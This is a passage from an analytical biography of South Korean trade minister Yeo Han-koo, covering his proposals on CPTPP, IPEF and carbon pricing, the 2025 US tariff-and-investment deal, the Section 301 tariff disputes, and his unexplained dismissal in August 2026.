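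Security was a theme throughout the paper. Yeo listed measures that governments now justified on security grounds, including export controls on semiconductors and AI, foreign investment screening, and a proposed US ban on Chinese software in connected cars. He wanted CPTPP members to clarify when security could justify restrictions on data. He told Cutler that governments also had to decide whether to bring export controls and investment screening under the WTO. Yeo had run South Korea's controls on Russia as minister, but he drew no lessons from that experience in the paper.

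It does use another episode from his first term, China's restriction of urea exports in late 2021. South Korea needed urea for the fluid that cleans diesel exhaust and bought more than 95 percent of its imports from China, so millions of trucks and cars risked coming to a halt. (The fluid's purpose is to cut nitrogen oxides, which pollute the air, though Yeo wrote that it reduces greenhouse gases.) He proposed that IPEF members map such weak points together, rehearse shortages, plan stockpiles and agree in advance on what each country would do. The proposal is practical, but he did not describe what he or his ministry had done during the crisis.

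He defended RCEP, which he had helped negotiate, mainly for its simple rules on where a product counts as made. Some Chinese importers of Korean goods had chosen RCEP over the agreement between China and South Korea because they found the paperwork easier, even though RCEP's tariffs were higher. Yeo called these cases anecdotal and acknowledged that there was little data on how far RCEP had moved supply chains. Critics had pointed out that factories relocating to Southeast Asia often bought more parts from China, which made supply chains longer without making them independent of China. In reply, Yeo predicted that local suppliers would learn to make the parts over time, given the right policies.

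He suggested that CPTPP members deal first with the best-prepared applicants and make informal consultations a regular step before any application. He wrote that South Korea had held "countless" such consultations with every member since 2013. It had still not applied, while seven other economies, including China and Taiwan, had applied and were waiting. His proposal would have helped South Korea move ahead of them.

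He also wrote that South Korea already had bilateral trade agreements with every CPTPP member except Mexico. South Korea has no such agreement with Japan either, and the two countries are linked only through RCEP. The error matters because smaller Korean manufacturers had feared competition from Japan when he promoted CPTPP membership as minister.

Cutler noted that Yeo had written several pieces in support of IPEF. He conceded that its main faults were that it gave members no better access to the American market and that its talks on trade, including digital trade, had failed. He blamed Washington more than the other members for the deadlock on trade, and worried that Asian countries would copy Chinese digital standards if the United States offered none. To make IPEF more valuable to its members, he proposed opening the Inflation Reduction Act's tax credits to them. Buyers of electric cars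 could claim up to $7,500, but the rules on where battery minerals came from shut out producers such as Indonesia and the Philippines. The proposal depended on this credit, which Congress ended in 2025.

### Carbon and trade

As minister, Yeo had wanted the WTO and the OECD to work out a common approach to carbon pricing. By late 2024 he was looking to smaller groups, and suggested that the European Union and CPTPP countries recognise each other's carbon pricing systems. An exporter that had already paid for its emissions at home could then avoid paying again under the EU's border charge on carbon-intensive imports, which was due to take effect in 2026. He gave no formula for comparing a carbon price in one country with a different system in another, which is the hard part of any such agreement.

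The United States and the EU had failed to agree on trade terms for low-carbon steel, so Yeo proposed that the EU take up the subject with South Korea and Japan. He also thought IPEF could support a regional market in carbon credits, with South Korea, Japan, Australia and Singapore as buyers and countries such as Indonesia and Vietnam as sellers. IPEF's members would write common standards for counting and certifying the credits.

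An IPEF forum in Singapore had identified about $23 billion in possible clean energy investments, and Yeo told Cutler that what mattered was how much of it turned into actual projects. He named red tape as one obstacle and wanted governments to help investors through it.

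## Second term, tariff talks and dismissal, 2025–2026

President Lee Jae-myung named Yeo Minister for Trade on 10 June 2025, six days after taking office and four weeks before an American tariff deadline. Trump had suspended April's 25 percent tariff on South Korean goods for 90 days, until 8 July. The tariff was one of the country-by-country rates he called "reciprocal".

The talks had made limited progress by June. South Korea had held two rounds under a caretaker government after the Constitutional Court removed President Yoon from office. The trade ministry reported progress in six areas that Washington had proposed, including non-tariff measures, digital trade and rules of origin, but left further decisions to the next administration, according to The Korea Times' *Seasoned trade chief to navigate US tariff challenges*.

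Lee's office chose Yeo largely because he had dealt with the first Trump administration from the embassy in Washington. The presidential spokesperson, Kang Yu-jung, said she expected him to take the lead in economic diplomacy, Korea JoongAng Daily reported. Jang Sang-sik, who heads the Korea International Trade Association's research institute, said Yeo's years at PIIE had kept him in touch with American trade policy. Another expert, who asked for anonymity, mentioned his contacts in Washington and saw "no weaknesses in his profile", though people who will have to work with a new minister tend to praise him. The choice made sense because, with a month to go, a newcomer would have spent much of the time learning the subject.

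In his inaugural speech on 12 June, Yeo argued that the United States needed South Korea too, The Korea Times reported. He wanted the talks to produce wider cooperation in industry, investment and technology, including artificial intelligence. He enlarged the negotiating task force to cover industry and energy as well as trade. South Korea had few tariffs left to cut, because KORUS had already removed nearly all its duties on American goods. Yeo had asked to meet American officials and was still waiting for an answer. The United States was negotiating with 18 other countries at the time.

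### The 2025 deal

The July deadline passed without an agreement, and Trump moved it to 1 August. On 30 July the two governments agreed on the outline of a deal under which the United States would charge a 15 percent tariff instead of 25 percent, and South Korea would invest $350 billion there. As a researcher, Yeo had hoped investment would earn South Korea a full exemption.

It took another three months to work out what the pledge meant. Lee and Trump finalised the terms at a summit in Gyeongju on 29 October, according to *Real work begins after South Korea-US fact sheet finalised* (Ahn Sung-mi, 2025). The White House published the text as the *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump's Meeting* (2025), dated 13 November.

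The $350 billion consists of $200 billion for strategic investments and $150 billion for shipbuilding, according to The Korea Times' *Trump to unveil $200 billion investment in US projects by S. Korea* (2026). South Korea does not have to pay more than $20 billion in any one year, a limit Seoul had wanted because raising dollars faster could weaken the won. The law firm Thompson Hine (2025) lists the main sectors for investment as shipbuilding, energy, semiconductors, pharmaceuticals, critical minerals, artificial intelligence, and quantum computing.

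In return, the United States also cut its Section 232 tariffs on Korean cars, car parts and wood products to 15 percent. South Korea made regulatory concessions too, agreeing to abolish the 50,000-vehicle limit on cars built to US safety standards. The 2018 KORUS amendments had raised that limit, according to the *Fact Sheet* from the Office of the US Trade Representative.

Shortly after the summit, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said publicly that semiconductor tariffs were not part of the deal, contradicting the South Korean government's account, according to an article on the website of Vietnam's WTO Center. In the November text, the United States promised to treat Korean chips no less favourably than those of competitors, Asia Business Daily's *White House* reported. The obvious competitor is Taiwan. So Seoul was right that the deal covered chips, but it obtained a promise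 of equal treatment rather than a tariff rate. This was much less than the formal semiconductor agreement that Yeo and Wolff had proposed in 2024.

### Yeo and Kim Jung-kwan

Yeo and the head of his ministry, Kim Jung-kwan, worked on the deal, and news reports often credit both with all of it. Kim dealt with Lutnick and led the talks on which American projects South Korea would pay for. Yeo usually dealt with the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, whose office handles trade agreements and foreign regulations.

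In August 2026, after Lee dismissed Yeo, Kim said that Yeo had mainly handled non-tariff matters and free trade agreements, according to Lee Gyu-lee's *Trade minister's ouster raises concerns over Korea's response to US pressure* (2026). Kim was trying to reassure people that Yeo's departure would leave no gap, so he had a reason to describe Yeo's job narrowly. The same article says that Yeo handled both tariff and non-tariff issues in the follow-up talks, and NewsTomato's *'한·미 관세협상 총괄' 여한구 통상교섭본부장 직권면직* (2026) describes him as in overall charge of both.

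Their work overlapped. Yeo spoke in March 2026 at the National Assembly's special committee on the American investment projects, and Kim pressed Washington that summer to keep its new tariffs within the agreed limit. Still, Kim's account fits the recorded meetings better than the broader descriptions do. Kim was mostly responsible for carrying out the investment pledge, while Yeo handled the regulatory disputes and the dealings with Greer's office, which became more important in 2026.

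### The Supreme Court ruling

In January 2026 Trump threatened to raise the tariff back to 25 percent, complaining that South Korea was slow to invest. Kim met Lutnick in Washington on 29 January to calm the dispute. On 20 February the US Supreme Court struck down the reciprocal tariffs, ruling that Trump had exceeded his authority under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

The decision meant that Seoul had promised $350 billion largely to reduce an unlawful tariff. Andrew Yeo, Victor Cha and Ahn Duk-geun (2026) discussed the consequences the next day in *Navigating uncertainty in US-ROK economic ties*. Cha, of the research institute CSIS, expected Lee to leave the deal unchanged because it also covered shipbuilding and possibly nuclear submarines. He thought that asking Trump for a smaller pledge "could be a disaster for Seoul". Ahn, who had succeeded Yeo Han-koo as trade minister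 in 2022, pointed out that the memorandum on the investments made them independent of the tariffs, so the ruling did not release South Korea from its promise.

Trump had already imposed a 10 percent tariff on all countries under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows such tariffs for only 150 days. Ahn expected the administration to turn next to Section 301, which allows tariffs in response to foreign practices that Washington considers unfair. He thought this would be harder for Seoul to accept because a Section 301 tariff comes with a formal accusation against a particular country.

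### The Section 301 inquiries

In March 2026 Greer's office opened two sets of investigations. One covered 60 economies, including South Korea, which was accused of failing to stop imports of goods made with forced labour in other countries. The other covered 16 economies suspected of building more factory capacity than their markets needed.

In early June the office proposed tariffs of 10 or 12.5 percent over forced labour, with the higher rate for South Korea and 53 others. Yeo met Greer in Paris within days. Afterwards he said the two governments should settle this case and future trade disputes under the existing deal, without new tariffs, according to Prokerala's *S. Korean trade minister meets USTR to resolve pending issues* (2026).

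He got only part of what he asked for. He met Greer again in Washington on 21 July, and three days later the 12.5 percent tariff took effect as the temporary 10 percent tariff expired. But South Korea's fallback position held. The trade ministry had insisted that Section 301 tariffs must not take the total above 15 percent, and it said Washington had reaffirmed the deal, according to The Korea Times' *Korea says US to honor 15% tariff cap regarding new Section 301* (2026). The ministry expected the announcement to reduce uncertainty. In effect, Seoul had begun to treat the 15 percent rate, which it had accepted to get the deal, as a ceiling on any new tariffs Trump imposed.

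This was a sensible use of a weak agreement. Ahn had noted that the deal was not based on international trade rules, and that South Korea could do little if Washington changed the tariff. As a researcher, Yeo had made a similar complaint about IPEF, that its commitments were not binding, but as minister he had to rely on an agreement with much the same defect.

### Coupang, drones and other business

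Yeo's argument that disputes belonged within the deal was harder to apply to Coupang, an online retailer that does most of its business in South Korea but lists its shares in the United States. The Korea Times' *Korea's chief trade negotiator fired amid growing US tariff pressure* (2026) reported that by August 2026 the two governments disagreed over fines against the company for a leak of personal data. A ceiling on tariffs does not settle whether a country may fine a company under its privacy law. The White House fact sheet is also an exhibit in the US Trade Representative's Section 301 file on Coupang, which suggests that South Korea's critics were citing the deal too.

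On 13 August Trump imposed new tariffs on drones and their parts. The rate for South Korea was 15 percent, again matching the figure in the deal.

Yeo also tried to reduce South Korea's dependence on the American market. According to Choi Young-soo and Kim Ha-young (최영수·김하영, 2026), in *여한구 통상본부장 "글로벌 통상질서 흔들려…규범 재정립할 시점"*, he told trade specialists in Seoul on 20 March that the global trading order was shaking and that it was time to help restore the system and redefine its rules. In June he promised a wider network of trade partners and a more aggressive policy of removing obstacles for exporters, in a speech to the 30-member advisory committee that also discussed the CPTPP. The ministry had just renewed the committee with experts on AI, digital industries and consumer goods, according to Park Ji-young (박지영, 2026), in *여한구 본부장 "통상 네트워크 다변화하고, 공세적 통상정책 펼칠 것"*. Exports had passed $700 billion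 in 2025, and those for January to May 2026 were the highest on record.

### Criticism of the deal

Domestic opponents objected mainly to the size of the pledge and how Lee had made it. Cho Yong-sul, a spokesperson for the conservative People Power Party, said Lee had promised $350 billion without national consensus and now faced American pressure to pay quickly, according to the business daily 헤럴드경제's *국힘, 통상본부장 전격 직권면직에 '비상식적…교체이유 밝혀야'* (2026). The Supreme Court ruling strengthened this objection. Cha said some members of Lee's own party wanted to reopen the talks and reduce the pledge.

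The government answered that the agreement had secured a balance of interests worth keeping. It also said the strategic investments would stay within the $200 billion limit, according to Lee Gyu-lee (2026) in *Korea selects Texas power plant as 1st US investment project*.

Whether South Korea promised too much depends on what it would have faced without the deal, and the evidence on that is mixed. The forced-labour tariff makes the deal look like poor value, since Greer's office had proposed the same 12.5 percent rate for China. The lower tariff on cars is a better argument for the deal. The court's ruling did not affect Section 232 tariffs, so without the deal Korean carmakers would probably still have been paying 25 percent while Japanese and European rivals paid 15. Neither point answers the complaint about consensus, which concerns how Lee made the promise.

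### Dismissal

Yeo attended a meeting of economic ministers in Seoul on Thursday 13 August 2026. The next day the Ministry of Personnel Management notified him of his dismissal, which took effect at 12 a.m. on Saturday 15 August.

Lee used ex officio dismissal (직권면직), which ends an official's public service whether or not the official agrees. Park Ji-eun (박지은, 2026) noted in *여한구 통상교섭본부장 전격 경질…후임 없이 공석* that this is unusual for a senior political appointee. Lee had no successor ready.

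Neither the president's office nor the trade ministry gave a reason for Yeo's dismissal. The ministry said such decisions fell within "the authority and political judgment of the appointing authority" and that it would be inappropriate to comment on the background. A senior government official told the news agency Yonhap that the dismissal was unrelated to the tariff negotiations. Yeo denied any misconduct and said he would consider legal action over false reports.

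The official, who spoke anonymously, ruled out one explanation but gave no other. When Lee appointed a successor six days later, The Korea Times wrote that the reasons were still unknown. As of early December 2026, the government had published no explanation, and there were no reports of a lawsuit by Yeo or a new post for him.

Critics worried about the timing of the dismissal as much as the lack of explanation. Heo Yoon, a professor of international trade at Sogang University, told Lee Gyu-lee that Washington already thought the first investment project was moving slowly. Heo said Yeo was one of the two main officials coordinating it, so the Americans might take his removal as a sign that South Korea was stalling. Lee Jun-seok, who leads the small Reform Party, made the same point on Facebook and called for a successor to be named at once. Cho asked what secret the government wanted to hide.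 On 17 August opposition parties were still demanding the reason for the dismissal and a succession plan, according to the daily 서울신문's *野 "여한구 '묻지마 경질' 이유부터…대미협상 문제 시그널"* (2026).

The ministry replied that it was making every effort to prevent disruption. Kim flew to Washington on 16 August and said the deputy minister would cover Yeo's responsibilities. The deputy could handle the paperwork but could not simply take over Yeo's contacts among American officials and legislators.

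### Park Jung-sung and the deal after August

On 21 August, Lee appointed the deputy, Park Jung-sung, Minister for Trade. Kang said Park offered continuity because he had led the working-level talks with the United States on tariffs and investment. Park called the investment projects the greatest challenge and opportunity in relations with Washington, according to The Korea Times' *New trade chief vows all-out efforts to manage Seoul-Washington trade risks* (2026).

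The first project came later than planned. In July Kim hoped to announce it as early as August, according to The Korea Times' *Korea, US expected to unveil 1st investment project as early as August* (2026). When he landed in Washington after the dismissal, he was aiming for early September and admitted that more issues were unresolved than he had expected. He presented the project to a National Assembly committee on 22 September. The dismissal may have delayed it somewhat, but Heo's remark about American impatience shows that it was already running late.

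It is a $22.3 billion gas-fired power plant in Encinal, Texas, which Seoul expects to supply semiconductor plants and AI data centres. The first stage should open in 2029 and the whole plant in 2032, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The two governments say they will expand the role of Korean companies in equipping, building and running it. If they do, some of the money will return to Korea through exports. On 30 September Washington also announced plans for eight nuclear reactors and a $54 billion gas project in Alaska, though the department describes the Alaskan project only as a plan to work together.

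On 25 November, USTR (2026) found in its second Section 301 inquiry that practices in 14 economies had led to excess manufacturing capacity. It proposed adding at most 2.5 percentage points to the 12.5 percent tariff already in force on South Korea, according to The Korea Times' *US proposes excess capacity tariffs on Korean goods within agreed 15% ceiling* (2026). This would bring the total up to the 15 percent that Yeo and Kim had defended in the summer. Goods already subject to Section 232 tariffs, such as cars, semiconductors and steel, would be exempt. China would face 20 percent.

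Washington's evidence included South Korea's goods trade surplus with the United States, which rose from $28.5 billion in 2021 to $55.2 billion in 2025 (Jeong Seung-pil [정승필], 2026, *美, 과잉생산 관세...한국 15% 상한 유지 25% 인상 가능성 열어둬*). Washington also cited two Korean companies' dominance in memory chips. Seoul replied that the surplus came from closer links between the two countries' supply chains, much as Yeo had argued at PIIE, and that Korean factories' output depended on companies' decisions and market demand.

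Greer's office warned that the rate could rise above the ceiling to 25 percent if consultations fail or South Korea does not keep its commitments, according to *Korea challenges US claims of state-led overcapacity* (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026). Yeo had returned to office in June 2025 to negotiate down the same 25 percent rate. The office will take written comments until 5 January 2027 and open public hearings on 25 January.
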